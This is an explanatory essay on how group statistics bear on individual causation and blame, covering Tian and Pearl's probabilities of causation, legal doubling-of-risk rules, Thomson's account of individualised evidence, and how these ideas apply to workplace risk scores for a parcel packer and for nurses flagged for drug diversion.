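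## From a worker's average effect to a single outcome

Suppose the depot removes confounding by assigning parcels by lottery, so that Lee packs the same mix of goods as his colleagues. Over many thousands of parcels, 2.7% of his arrive damaged, against 1.8% of theirs. This establishes general causation, meaning that Lee's packing raises the damage rate. A customer now returns a broken vase that Lee packed, and the manager wants to know whether Lee broke it. That is a question of specific causation, and a higher damage rate, however well established, is consistent with a wide range of answers.

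### A third of the broken parcels

Of every 1,000 parcels, Lee breaks 27 and his colleagues would have broken 18. His risk ratio is 27 ÷ 18 = 1.5, and 9 of his 27 breakages, or a third, are in excess of what colleagues would have had. This share is the excess fraction,

excess fraction = (p − q) ÷ p = 1 − 1/RR,

where p is Lee's damage rate, q is his colleagues' rate and RR is the risk ratio.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that a further assumption is needed to conclude that there is a one-in-three chance that Lee is to blame for the vase. The manager wants to know the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that an outcome which occurred would not have occurred without the suspected cause. Here it is the probability that the vase would have arrived whole if a colleague had packed it, given that Lee packed it and it broke. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical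 Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, argues that backward-looking questions, unlike forward-looking ones, seem to require this kind of reasoning about what would have happened.

The depot never sees how one parcel fares with both packers. Each of the three versions below divides 1,000 parcels differently:

| How the parcel would fare | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
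| Breaks whoever packs it | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Breaks only if Lee packs it | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Breaks only if a colleague packs it | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Arrives whole either way | 973 | 964 | 955 |
| Share of Lee's breakages that a colleague would have avoided | 1/3 | 2/3 | All |

Lee breaks 27 parcels and his colleagues 18 in every version, so no amount of data on damage rates can tell the versions apart. Tian and Pearl proved that without confounding, and with a risk ratio of at least 1, the rates imply only that

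1 − 1/RR ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − q)/p.

For Lee, (1 − q)/p is 0.982 ÷ 0.027, or about 36, so the upper limit is 1. The probability that a colleague would have delivered the vase intact is therefore between one third and 1. These bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. The upper limit drops below 1 only if p and q add up to more than 1, and the rates of breakages, thefts and deaths at work are almost never that high.

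Ann's case is similar. She took an aspirin and her headache went away. If 30% of people in a trial recovered with aspirin and 12% without it, the probability that Ann recovered because of the aspirin is at least 60% and could be 100%. Dawid and colleagues stress that even the largest, best-run trial would not remove this uncertainty.

### When the lower bound is exact

In version A, Lee never saves a parcel that a colleague would have broken. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity, and epidemiologists often call it "no prevention". If it holds and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is exactly 1 − 1/RR, or a third for Lee.

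The assumption is often reasonable for a poison, which seldom protects anybody from the disease it causes, but it is much less reasonable for a packer. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 parcels are tall boxes and the rest are flat. Lee breaks 20 of the tall boxes where his colleagues would break 5, and 7 of the flat ones where they would break 13. The totals are still 27 for Lee and 18 for his colleagues. But Lee must be saving at least 6 flat boxes that a colleague would have broken, and at least 15 of his 27 breakages, or 56%, would not have happened with a colleague. If the vase was in a tall box, that share is at least 15 out of 20, or 75%. If it was in a flat one, the lower bound is zero.

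One recorded detail therefore changes the minimum from 33% to either 75% or 0%. Kuroki (2012) derived narrower bounds from measured characteristics in this way in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives them from partial knowledge of what causes what.

Data on cases exposed in the ordinary way, outside a trial, can also be informative. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had chosen to take a certain drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, an excess fraction of only 12.5%. Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users died and 28 of the 1,000 non-users, which makes the drug look almost protective. But the trial implies that 28 of any 2,000 such patients would die without the drug, and the non-users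 already account for all 28. None of the users would have died without it, so the drug must have killed Mr. A. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but a depot that assigns some parcels by lottery should also keep records of its ordinary assignments, since the two together may show more than the lottery alone.

### Doubling the risk

American courts have had to use rates like these to decide individual cases. Someone who sues over a drug or a chemical usually has to show that it more likely than not caused the illness. If exposure more than doubles the risk, the risk ratio (RR) is above 2 and 1 − 1/RR is above one half. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as their criterion.

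A leading statement of the rule comes from *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), in which the Supreme Court of Texas found the evidence legally insufficient to show that Bendectin, a drug Kelly Havner's mother had taken for morning sickness, caused Kelly's birth defect. The court gave the example of a disease that affects 6 in every 1,000 people who do not take a drug. If 9 in 1,000 users get it, 6 of the 9 would presumably have got it anyway, so the drug probably did not cause any particular case. If more than 12 in 1,000 users get it, the drug may be more likely than not to have caused a particular case. The ratio of 9 to 6 is the same as Lee's, so under this rule his damage rate could not show that he broke the vase.

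In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011), the Supreme Court of Texas repeated that, besides showing a doubled risk, plaintiffs must resemble the people studied and exclude other plausible causes with reasonable certainty. Leonel Garza, who was 71 and had severe heart disease, died after taking the painkiller Vioxx for 25 days. One trial had found five times as many heart attacks among Vioxx users as among users of another painkiller, but its patients took twice Garza's dose for a median of nine months. The court rejected the family's claim because they did not have two sound studies showing a statistically significant doubling of risk in conditions like Garza's.

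It also described the doubling as a threshold for proving general causation, which confuses the two questions. A good study with a ratio of 1.5 can establish that a drug causes some illnesses, just as the lottery shows that Lee causes some breakages, but it can't identify which ones.

The opposite confusion is to treat strong evidence of a general effect as strong evidence about one case. *Causation in Tort* (Sunstein and Meadow, 2007) describes a hypothetical suit over a premature baby who died of a breathing disorder after an obstetrician failed to give the mother steroids. Steroids lower the rate of the disorder from 40% to 28%, and the plaintiff's expert cites trials in which the probability of such a large difference arising by chance is below 1 in 10,000. The defence expert accepts this but points out that, of every 40 babies who develop the disorder without steroids, only 12 (30%)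 would have escaped it with them. The tiny p-value shows that the effect is real but doesn't measure its size. A manager who reads that Lee's damage rate is "significantly" above normal could easily make the same mistake as the plaintiff's expert.

The defence's 30% is only a minimum, because it assumes that steroids never cause the disorder in a baby who would otherwise have escaped it. This is the main weakness of the doubling rule, because a ratio below 2 does not make causation improbable, even though a ratio above 2 makes it probable. *Epidemiological evidence in law* (Broadbent, 2015) concludes that the epidemiology alone leaves the question open in such cases. We therefore can't conclude from a ratio of 1.5 that Lee probably broke it or that Lee probably didn't.

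Broadbent adds that something can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Smoking may cause lung cancer in a person whose genes would otherwise have caused it later. Similarly, Lee's loose packing may have let the vase crack on the conveyor an hour before the van hit a pothole that would have smashed it no matter who packed it or how. The probability that Lee caused the damage can therefore be higher than the probability of necessity.

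Timing causes a related difficulty because courts also count an exposure as a cause if it only made the harm happen sooner, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives the example of two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies early and that person's twin dies later, while the other pair both survive. At the end of the study, one of two people has died in each group, so the risk ratio is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, even though the exposure shortened one person's life. A legal blog post, Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), replies that researchers can calculate risks for particular periods after exposure. That would work here if the period ended between the two deaths. The problem hardly affects Lee, since parcels mostly arrive broken or whole, but it would affect a nurse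 whose patients were already dying.

Judges also disagree about the rule. A dissent in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2014) objects to requiring proof of a doubled risk from asbestos when even low exposure can cause the cancer in question. South Korea's Supreme Court was stricter in a smoking case, refusing to infer the cause of an individual's lung cancer from epidemiology as long as other risk factors might have been responsible. Broadbent answers that if smokers are 20 times as likely to get the disease, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 95%, and that the court confused proof that causation is probable with proof that it is certain.

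### Ruling out other causes

Plaintiffs usually try to get from a group's rate of illness to the cause of one person's illness with a differential etiology, which is a process of elimination. A doctor lists the plausible causes of the patient's illness, checks each against the patient's history and test results, and discards those that do not fit.

The depot could do the same with the vase. Suppose version A is correct, and of the 18 breakages that would have happened anyway, 12 come from crushing in the van, 4 from flaws in manufacture and 2 from rarer causes. An inspector finds no crush marks on the carton and no flaw in the china. If those checks are reliable, the vase is either one of the 9 that only Lee would have broken or one of the 2 with a rare cause. The probability that Lee's packing made the difference rises from 33% to 9 ÷ 11, or 82%.

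The inspector has learned nothing about what Lee did. The increase comes entirely from the absence of other explanations, and it depends on first showing that Lee's packing breaks parcels, since otherwise he would not be a suspect. Sridharan (2025) points out in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* that a differential etiology considers only plausible causes, so it leaves open the possibility that the harm came about in an extraordinary way.

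### Fumes and buses

Sridharan uses this point to set a puzzle with two invented cases. In the first, a negligently driven bus injures Sal, who did not see whose bus it was but can show that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on local routes. Most people think it would be wrong to hold the company liable on that basis, and courts generally agree. In the second, the Nuclear Dump Company illegally emits fumes known to cause a rare disease called blue lung. Maria, who lives nearby, develops the disease, and her doctor testifies that the fumes very probably caused it. Courts generally accept this kind of evidence.

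Yet Maria's evidence also appears to be statistical. It consists of a raised rate among exposed people and the ruling out of rival causes, and her doctor would have testified the same way if one of the rare causes had been at work. Sridharan argues that the usual explanations of what is wrong with Sal's evidence, such as the philosopher Judith Thomson's demand for a suitable causal link between the event and the evidence, would disqualify Maria's too.

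Sridharan's tentative solution is to distinguish direct from indirect statistical evidence. Direct evidence answers the question before the court, namely whether the defendant more likely than not caused this injury. Maria's doctor gives an answer, the judge can examine the doctor's methods, and the company can cross-examine. Sal's 80% is indirect. To get from it to a verdict, jurors must assume that Blue buses use the road in question, that the bus did not come from out of town, and that Blue's drivers are not much better trained than its competitor's. Sridharan calls this a "private epistemic journey", and the company has no opportunity to contest its steps. Jurors should also suspect that Sal picked the most favourable statistic he could find. (Another of Sridharan's arguments fails on arithmetic. A juror who is only 70% sure that a bus was involved is supposed to think the company probably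 not liable, but 70% of 80% is 56%.)

The distinction is less firm than it sounds. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, argues that all evidence of this kind of causation is circumstantial, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Maria's doctor infers the cause just as the jurors would, but does so in public. An expert's inference is not enough by itself, however. Sridharan thinks courts should reject an expert who infers the cause of one illness from the general rate alone, or who recites a bus company's market share. The doctor's testimony therefore seems to be acceptable partly because it can be challenged and partly because it rests on an inquiry into Maria's own case. Sridharan offers the distinction mainly as an account of legal practice, and it does not show that the probability is sounder in one case than in the other.

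A manager is not bound by the rules of evidence, but the reasons behind Sridharan's proposal apply at the depot too. Lee's risk ratio of 1.5 is only indirect evidence about the vase. To conclude that he broke it, the manager has to assume that the vase was a typical parcel and the van was no rougher than usual, and Lee can't dispute assumptions that nobody has told him about. The depot also chose the statistic, and when software tracks dozens of measures, almost any worker will look bad on at least one.

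People can make some inferences without an expert. Abraham describes a 250-pound railway passenger who fell on unlit stairs while hurrying to a train at two in the morning. The railway argued that she might have fallen even in daylight, but the court held it liable because its negligence had greatly multiplied the chances of an accident. Everyone knows that people fall in the dark, and a manager knows that china breaks in a badly padded box, but nobody knows from ordinary experience what a risk score implies about one vase.

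Suppose the software reports an 82% probability that Lee's packing broke the vase. This is direct evidence in form, because it answers the manager's question. But on Sridharan's account, the doctor's answer deserves weight because the court can vet the method and the other side can question it. Unless Lee can find out which causes the software ruled out and how, the depot has only replaced the manager's private reasoning with the software's. This demand for scrutiny seems to be the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on a sharp line between direct and indirect evidence. Lee's case still differs from Maria's because the company there had admitted negligence, while Lee has admitted nothing. Lee also chooses what to do, unlike a chemical, and some philosophers think this limits what statistics can establish about him.

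### Looking inside the box

The manager can often do better than eliminating other causes, because a broken parcel may show how it was packed. Suppose that, as in Finn's case, 6% of thinly padded boxes break and 1% of well-padded ones, whoever packs them. Lee pads 34% of his boxes thinly and his colleagues 16% of theirs, which gives the breakage rates of 2.7% and 1.8%. The customer has returned the vase in its original box.

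Checking the box's padding can justify conclusions that Lee's damage rate alone could not. If the box is well padded, his bad habit played no part in this breakage, and his higher damage rate is no longer a reason to think he broke the vase. If the padding is thin, the probability that good padding would have saved the vase is at least 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

The original excess fraction of a third came from comparing Lee with colleagues who themselves skimp on padding in about one box in six. If Lee had padded every box properly, at least 17 of the 27 breakages (63%) would have been avoided. Negligence law uses this second kind of comparison. Abraham explains that the test is what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. By that standard, at least 8 of the colleagues' 18 breakages were avoidable too.

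Once the manager has seen the padding, the flag on Lee adds no evidence about what damaged the vase. If an unflagged colleague had packed it just as thinly, the probability that the thin padding caused the damage would still be at least 83%.

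## Naked statistical evidence and the demand for a causal link

Checking the padding in the vase's box seems fairer to Lee than relying on his damage rate, even if the two were equally likely to mislead. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, illustrate this with two versions of the Blue Bus Company case that have the same probability of error. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as one of the company's. In the other, the only evidence is the company's 70% share of the local buses. Courts will typically accept the witness but not the market share, although either would mislead them in about 30 cases out of 100.

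Enoch and colleagues argue that the market share, like the witness's evidence, indicates something about this particular bus, so saying that the witness's evidence is about this bus only renames the problem. Individualised evidence is the kind that bears on the particular person or event, and we need an account of it that explains why the witness provides it and the market share doesn't.

### Four thought experiments

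Philosophers have mostly tested such accounts on invented cases. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes one in which Mrs Smith is driving home late when a cab weaves towards her. She swerves into a parked car and breaks both legs. She saw that the weaving vehicle was a cab but did not see its colour. The town has two cab companies, and Red Cab ran six of every ten cabs out that night. The probability that a red cab caused the accident is therefore 0.6, which seems to be enough for a civil claim, yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay. Nobody doubts that the accident happened or that the cab driver was at fault, so the only open question is whose cab caused it.

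In Thomson's second case, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice killed him is 0.95, higher than in the first case, and Thomson cites a survey in which over two-thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 0.95 or less. We also know this time that the defendant is at fault, because Tice certainly attempted murder, so our reluctance to convict him of murder can't come from a fear of punishing someone blameless.

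In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and there is no testimony about who climbed the fence. The probability that any given spectator didn't pay is therefore 0.501. The same evidence applies to every spectator, so if the organisers could win against one, they could win against all of them and collect 1,000 entrance fees, including 499 from people who had already paid.

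In the prison-yard case, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. The remaining prisoner knew nothing of the plan and couldn't have stopped it. There is no further evidence, and the prosecutor charges a prisoner picked at random, who is 99% likely to have taken part. Neither a borderline probability nor a lazy investigation can explain our unease about this charge.

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects that in the rodeo and prison yard examples we start with a person and ask whether that person did something, whereas courts start with a specified act and ask who did it. If the charge is one particular stabbing, the chance that a random prisoner did it is 1 in 100, not 99 in 100. Schauer compares a man who admits in a bar to one of the city's ten recent burglaries but won't say which. A court won't convict him of an unspecified burglary,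 even if he is certainly a burglar. The objection is less convincing for the rodeo, since each spectator came in only once and the organisers could specify that entry. It doesn't apply to Red Cab, because Mrs Smith is suing over a particular accident.

Schauer's distinction matters for software because some flags mark a transaction, such as a nurse's withdrawal of fentanyl at 2.10 a.m., while others mark a nurse whose records resemble those of past thieves. A manager who accuses a nurse because of the second kind of flag can't say which dose the nurse is supposed to have stolen, so the nurse can't answer the accusation by accounting for a particular dose.

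### An argument against relying on flags

These cases suggest an argument that would rule out judging workers on flags alone:

1. An adverse judgment about a person needs individualised evidence.
2. Evidence is individualised only if it has a suitable causal connection with the fact it supports.
3. Model flags lack that connection.
4. So flags alone cannot justify an adverse judgment.

The first premise depends partly on what blame requires. The second is Thomson's, and others hold a similar view. Wright (2007), in *Loss of chance*, argues that proving what happened on one occasion requires concrete evidence from that occasion, and that naked statistics give only betting odds. The third premise is about software, and we can check it against the records the software uses.

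### Three kinds of causal link

Thomson describes three ways in which evidence can be connected with the claim that a red cab caused the accident.

- The fact would explain the evidence. A witness says that the cab looked red, and its being red would explain why it looked that way. The padding in Lee's box is evidence of this kind, because the way he packed it would explain what the customer found inside.
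- The evidence would explain the fact. Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, which turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain why one of them was weaving across the road. Similarly, a shortage of padding at Lee's bench that morning would explain a badly packed vase.
- Something else would explain both. Shortly after the accident, a red cab hits a parked car four blocks away, and its driver is plainly drunk. The driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. At the depot, the equivalent might be another box that Lee packed in the same few minutes with hardly any padding.

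The number of red cabs in town has none of these connections with the accident, in Thomson's view.

Evidence may be causally connected to one claim but not to a more specific one. Mrs Smith's belief that she saw a cab is individualised evidence that a cab was there, because a cab's presence would explain her belief. But it isn't individualised evidence of a *red* cab, since there is no reason to think the colour helped make the vehicle look like a cab. Thomson adds that a cab in which a Presbyterian minister had once ridden would also explain what Mrs Smith saw, but that nobody would call her testimony evidence about the minister.

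Thomson isn't objecting to numbers. In the lawsuit behind her example, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, the plaintiff offered no statistics, only the fact that the defendant had the sole franchise to run a bus line on that street, yet the court still complained of "mathematical chances". Conversely, statistics can be individualised. Suppose a rejected applicant shows that the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. The figures suggest that the employer intends to discriminate, and that intention would explain both the make-up of the workforce and the rejection. The figures are therefore linked to the rejection through a common cause, which is the third kind of link.

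In this example, the employment figures bear on the applicant's rejection only if discrimination produced them. If few people from the under-represented group had applied, the figures would be the same, but discrimination would not have caused them. Telling whether a statistic from a model is individualised can therefore require the sort of analysis that separates a worker's effect from a confounder's.

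### Why the link should matter

Thomson calls this a very hard question and looks for the answer in the difference between having good odds and knowing. The answer can't be that causal evidence makes the claim more probable, because a probability of 0.6 is already more than a civil claim needs, and she concedes that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic.

Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. He can be 95% confident that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it, even if Bert later loses. If the lottery had more tickets and Bert still held five, Alfred could be more confident, but he still wouldn't know. Alice, by contrast, has found out that the seller tore up the stub of Bertha's only ticket, and that the organisers will draw the winner from the stubs. If she concludes that Bertha will lose, she won't be right by luck, because the torn stub guarantees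 it. Causal evidence can also provide a guarantee from effect to cause. If only a red cab would have looked red to the witness, then the cab's looking red guarantees that it was red.

Someone who says "I know" also invites others to rely on what they say, and Thomson argues that this calls for more care when those others have more to lose. If you remember putting cold chicken in the fridge, you can tell a guest it is there, since the worst result is a wasted trip to the kitchen. If a mistake would be terrible for the guest, you should check first. A verdict goes further than an invitation, because officials will act on it. A jury that convicted by tossing a coin would wrong the defendant even if he were guilty. A jury that convicted Tice on the pellet count would have a good reason for its belief, but if the verdict were true, that would still be luck. Thomson thinks that people who demand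 individualised evidence are objecting to this luck.

Jurors need only be as sure that they have a guarantee as the standard of proof requires. This distinguishes the two bus cases. With the witness, jurors can be up to 70% confident that the bus looked like one of Blue Bus's because it was one, whereas with only the market share, they are 70% confident that Blue Bus did it but have no reason to think that anything in their evidence guarantees it.

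This is a good account of what bothers people but a less successful justification. Jurors who rely on a witness also depend on luck, at an earlier stage, because the witness could be wrong without their being able to tell. Thomson accepts this, because a rule against luck at every stage would mean that nobody knows anything. But she then needs to explain why one sort of luck is tolerable and the other isn't, and she offers mainly her "considerable sympathy" with those who feel the difference. Later philosophers have tried to explain it by asking whether the jurors would have held the same belief if it were false, whether a mistake would need explaining, or whether the jurors have knowledge.

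### Sorting the inputs to a score

Premise 3 applies to all flags alike, but a model's inputs differ in how they relate to what the worker did. A trace feature records something the suspected conduct could have produced, such as a missing vial. A membership feature places the worker in a group, such as agency staff, and would be the same whatever the worker did with the drug. Records of a worker's past are neither kind of feature and need separate treatment.

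| Feature | How theft of this dose might be connected with it | How it could arise without theft |
|---|---|---|
| Vial missing after the nurse's withdrawal | The theft would explain it | Someone miscounted, or a colleague took the vial |
| Leftover drug disposed of hours late | Swapping the drug for saline would explain it | A patient was in crisis, or no witness was free |
| Agency contract | No known link | The nurse was hired through an agency |
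| Night shift | Having fewer witnesses might help to explain the theft | The rota put the nurse on nights |
| Shortages after earlier withdrawals | A habit of stealing would explain both | The nurse charts carelessly or has the sickest patients |

The features in Knight and colleagues' drug-diversion model, such as late disposals and withdrawals with no dose on the chart, are all possible traces. Premise 3 is therefore false of flags that rest on them, but that doesn't make those flags strong evidence of theft. As with Mrs Smith's cab, we have to ask which claim the evidence is connected with. The cabinet logged the nurse's name because the nurse signed in, so the log is individualised evidence that the nurse withdrew the vial. The missing vial is individualised evidence that something happened to it. Neither shows that the nurse, rather than a colleague who passed the counter, took it.

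The night shift is harder to classify, because it resembles Thomson's drunken party. Darkness and empty corridors might help to explain a theft, just as the party would help to explain reckless driving. But the party was evidence against the company, which is liable whichever of its drivers drove drunk. It would be much weaker evidence against any one driver, since the others were at the party too. Working nights also doesn't distinguish a nurse from everyone else on the shift. Thomson says that evidence against Red Cab must give a causal role to some feature that sets its cabs apart from the others in town. Without that condition, premise 2 would exclude very little, because someone can tell a causal story about almost anything that predicts theft.

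A worker's past record may share a common cause with the new damage. Under the depot's lottery, Lee's excess breakages come from the way he packs, and the same habit would explain a smashed vase. On Thomson's account, his damage rate is then individualised evidence, even though the model computed it before he received the vase. Dana's rate is high because her supervisor gives her the glassware. That may help explain why her lamp broke, but it doesn't connect the breakage with anything she did. Even if the two packers had identical scores, only Lee's would be evidence of how he packed.

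Most scores combine several kinds of input. A model might start every withdrawal at 10 points, add 45 for a missing vial, 15 for a late disposal, 20 for night work and 25 for an agency contract, and flag anything above 60. Ruth, a permanent nurse on days, has a missing vial and a late disposal, so she scores 70. Joan, an agency nurse on nights, has only a late disposal and also scores 70. If the hospital recalculates both scores as if each were a permanent day nurse, Ruth stays at 70 and Joan drops to 25. The manager sees the same flag for both nurses, but Joan's depends on the groups she belongs to.

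The hospital may still have reason to keep the membership features, because information about a group can help to interpret a trace. Suppose thieves dispose of drugs late 40% of the time on either shift, honest day nurses do so 2% of the time, and honest night nurses do so 10% of the time because witnesses are scarce. A late disposal then multiplies the odds of theft by 20 for a day nurse but only by 4 for a night nurse, so a model that ignored the shift would exaggerate the case against night nurses. Using group information to interpret a trace is better than letting it raise a worker's score by itself.

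### Links that prove little

A causal link doesn't make evidence reliable. A witness with poor eyesight who thinks the cab looked red provides individualised evidence, and so does a badly calibrated sensor that registers a jolt at Dana's bench. Thomson grants this, and says critics are wrong to think her side values such evidence for being uniquely reliable. Some critics argue that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since our trust in a witness rests on how often such witnesses are right. Thomson can accept this too, and treat the statistics as a measure of how confident we should be that the causal link exists. A flag based on traces therefore meets the causal requirement, but a manager still needs to know how often such flags are wrong.

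Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, describes a case with a causal link but no individualised evidence. Hannah climbs the fence at a rodeo, and people in the ticket line copy her. The organisers count 1,000 spectators and 300 payments, pick Hannah at random and sue. Her gatecrashing caused the statistic they use against her, yet the evidence seems no better than in Cohen's case. Thomson could reply that *somebody's* having started the rush would explain the count, and that nothing before the court suggests it was Hannah, just as nothing in Mrs Smith's testimony suggested that the cab was red. But this reply makes individualised evidence depend on what the court has reason to believe as well as on causation, and it leaves largely unexplained what makes a causal link "suitable".

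Blome-Tillmann also argues that the causal account makes blameless wrongful convictions impossible, since an innocent person has no guilt that could have caused the evidence. This is a problem for the definition he attributes to Thomson, which requires the fact to have actually caused the evidence, but less of a problem for what she wrote. She speaks of a "putative" fact and asks jurors only to be sure enough that they have a guarantee, so careful jurors can still be wrong. His definition also leaves out two of her three kinds of link.

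Schmalbeck (1986), in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, doubts that there is any special kind of evidence here. If Red Cab operates most of the taxis, he suggests, that would also "causally explain" why it was a red cab. The party matters only because it makes a drunk Red Cab driver more likely, and a larger fleet does the same. Suppose Red Cab has 60 cabs out with a tenth of the drivers drunk, and Green Cab has 40 out with three-tenths of the drivers drunk after a party. Red Cab then has six drunk drivers and Green Cab has twelve, and fleet size matters to the calculation as much as the party does.

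This is correct about probability but seems less convincing about explanation, since the party would explain why a driver was weaving and the size of a fleet wouldn't. Schmalbeck's own explanation is that the evidence against Red Cab is too thin. Suppose 600 of the town's 1,000 cabs are red, but the accident happened during Red Cab's shift change, when half its fleet was out and 80% of its competitor's was. Then only 300 of the 620 cabs on the road were red, or 48%, and the case fails. A flag built on membership features is similarly fragile, because one more fact about the nurse might put the nurse in a group with a much lower rate. But thin evidence can't be the whole explanation, since people still hesitate in the prison-yard case, which rules out further facts.

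### When the worker can't explain

A manager might hope to close the gap by asking the worker. Schmalbeck imagines a tax authority that knows 60% of taxpayers in one income bracket overstate their charitable gifts by at least $500. He concludes that it could permissibly bill any taxpayer in that bracket for the tax on $500, since honest taxpayers can defend themselves with their records and testimony. Nesson (1979) opposes this reasoning in criminal trials in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, the source of the prison-yard case. American juries could infer that a man found at an illegal still was operating it, unless he explained his presence to their satisfaction. Nesson argues that if the general likelihood that such a man is guilty isn't enough to convict him, his silence becomes part of the prosecution's case, although he had no duty to answer until the prosecution had made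 its case.

Private employers don't have to follow the rules of criminal trials, but the same point about evidence applies to them. A nurse who hears in June that a disposal in February was five hours late may honestly not know why. If an honest nurse is about as likely as a thief to be unable to explain the delay, the lack of an explanation is almost no evidence of theft. It would be stronger evidence if the manager had asked the morning after the disposal.

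### Matches in a database

DNA evidence poses a problem for anyone who distrusts statistical evidence. In a "cold hit", police search a database for the profile found at a crime scene and identify a suspect they had no other reason to consider. The case against the suspect is then little more than the match and a figure for how rare the profile is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether cold hits are equivalent to the prison yard case, but some American appeal courts have allowed convictions on a cold hit alone. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), a judge wrote that a match with a one-in-a-quintillion chance of another source was sufficient if the place, amount and type of the material ruled out casual contact.

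One of Thomson's examples comes close to a DNA case, though she didn't discuss DNA. A witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man kill Bloggs, and Mullins fits the description. If one man in ten million fits it and there are a billion men, 100 men fit it and the chance that Mullins is the killer is only 1%. Now suppose that the killer also had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, as Mullins does, and that at most one man in 100 billion has this feature. Mullins is then almost certainly the only man who fits. Thomson says the evidence against him has now become individualised. The killer's appearance explains what the witness saw, and we don't need to distinguish Mullins from any other candidate.

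DNA fits this pattern. The person who bled at the scene caused the profile that the laboratory found, so the link exists, and the rarity figure tells us how many other people it could lead to. At one in a quintillion there is in effect nobody else. At one in 100 million, in a country of 60 million people, we would expect 0.6 others. If everyone were otherwise equally likely to be the source, the chance that the suspect is would be only a little over 60%. (Neither figure covers a mix-up at the laboratory.)

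But if rarity can turn a description into individualised evidence, it is unclear why a large enough market share can't. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise this problem for Thomson with a case in which Red Cab owns 99.9% of the cabs, which is still only a fact about market share. If 99 of 100 cabs were red, Red Cab would be as likely to have hit Mrs Smith as the one-eyed Mullins is to have killed Bloggs, about 99% in each case. The cases do differ, because we know the green cab exists and fits Mrs Smith's testimony just as well, whereas a second one-eyed man probably doesn't exist. But it is not obvious that this difference should decide who pays.

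Workplace records can occasionally narrow the candidates to one person. If 12 vials disappear from a cabinet, and only one employee opened it between the last correct count and each loss, the log singles out that employee, as the single eye singled out Mullins. The hospital would need to be sure that the log is accurate, that nobody borrowed the employee's password, and that it looked for losses on everyone's shifts before it noticed whose name kept appearing.

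## Other accounts of what statistics lack, and the view that they lack nothing

Thomson's causal link did not fully explain why a log that singles out one employee is better evidence than a high group rate. Later philosophers have mostly looked instead at the judgment someone forms on the evidence. Ruth and Joan, the two nurses the hospital's model scored at 70, are a useful test of their proposals. Ruth has a missing vial and a late disposal. Joan has only a late disposal, and most of her points come from her agency contract and night shift.

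### Would the manager have judged differently?

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argue that beliefs based on statistics alone lack sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, explains the idea with a lottery. If you conclude from the long odds that your ticket has lost, you would have concluded the same had it won, whereas checking the winning number in the newspaper would have shown you that it won. The two beliefs can be equally likely to be wrong, because the newspaper may misprint the number as rarely as a ticket wins, but only the belief based on the newspaper is sensitive.

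Suppose that both nurses stole and the thefts left the traces. Without the thefts, Ruth would have scored 10 and Joan 55, both below the threshold of 60. A manager who trusts the flags therefore has a sensitive belief about both nurses, although nearly four-fifths of Joan's score has nothing to do with what she did. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 50, the software would flag Joan whether or not she stole, so the belief about her would no longer be sensitive, even though the evidence against her would be the same.

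A false belief can never be sensitive, so Gardiner objects in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, as Blome-Tillmann did to the causal account, that courts can reasonably convict innocent people on misleading evidence. A manager also can't apply the sensitivity test without already knowing whether the nurse stole. Enoch and colleagues reply that sensitivity is a mark of *good* individualised evidence, whereas even good statistics lack it.

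Gardiner thinks that some statistical evidence does support sensitive beliefs. In one example, a laboratory contaminates the DNA samples of two men and can report only that one of them, Tom, is 90% likely to be a child's father. If Tom is the father, the result probably depends on that fact, so a belief based on the result is sensitive. Yet Gardiner considers the evidence inadequate for a finding against him.

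### When the group's rate decides

Enoch and colleagues think that courts should value sensitivity for a practical reason, not for its own sake. If a group's rate settles who gets punished, members of the group have less reason to obey the law.

Suppose a hospital suspends 22% of the agency night nurses who steal and 20% of those who don't, because its model gives so much weight to contract and shift. Stealing then raises an agency nurse's risk of suspension by only 2 percentage points. If the figures for permanent day nurses are 21% and 1%, stealing raises their risk by 20 points, so the hospital gives agency nurses less reason not to steal even though it suspends them more often.

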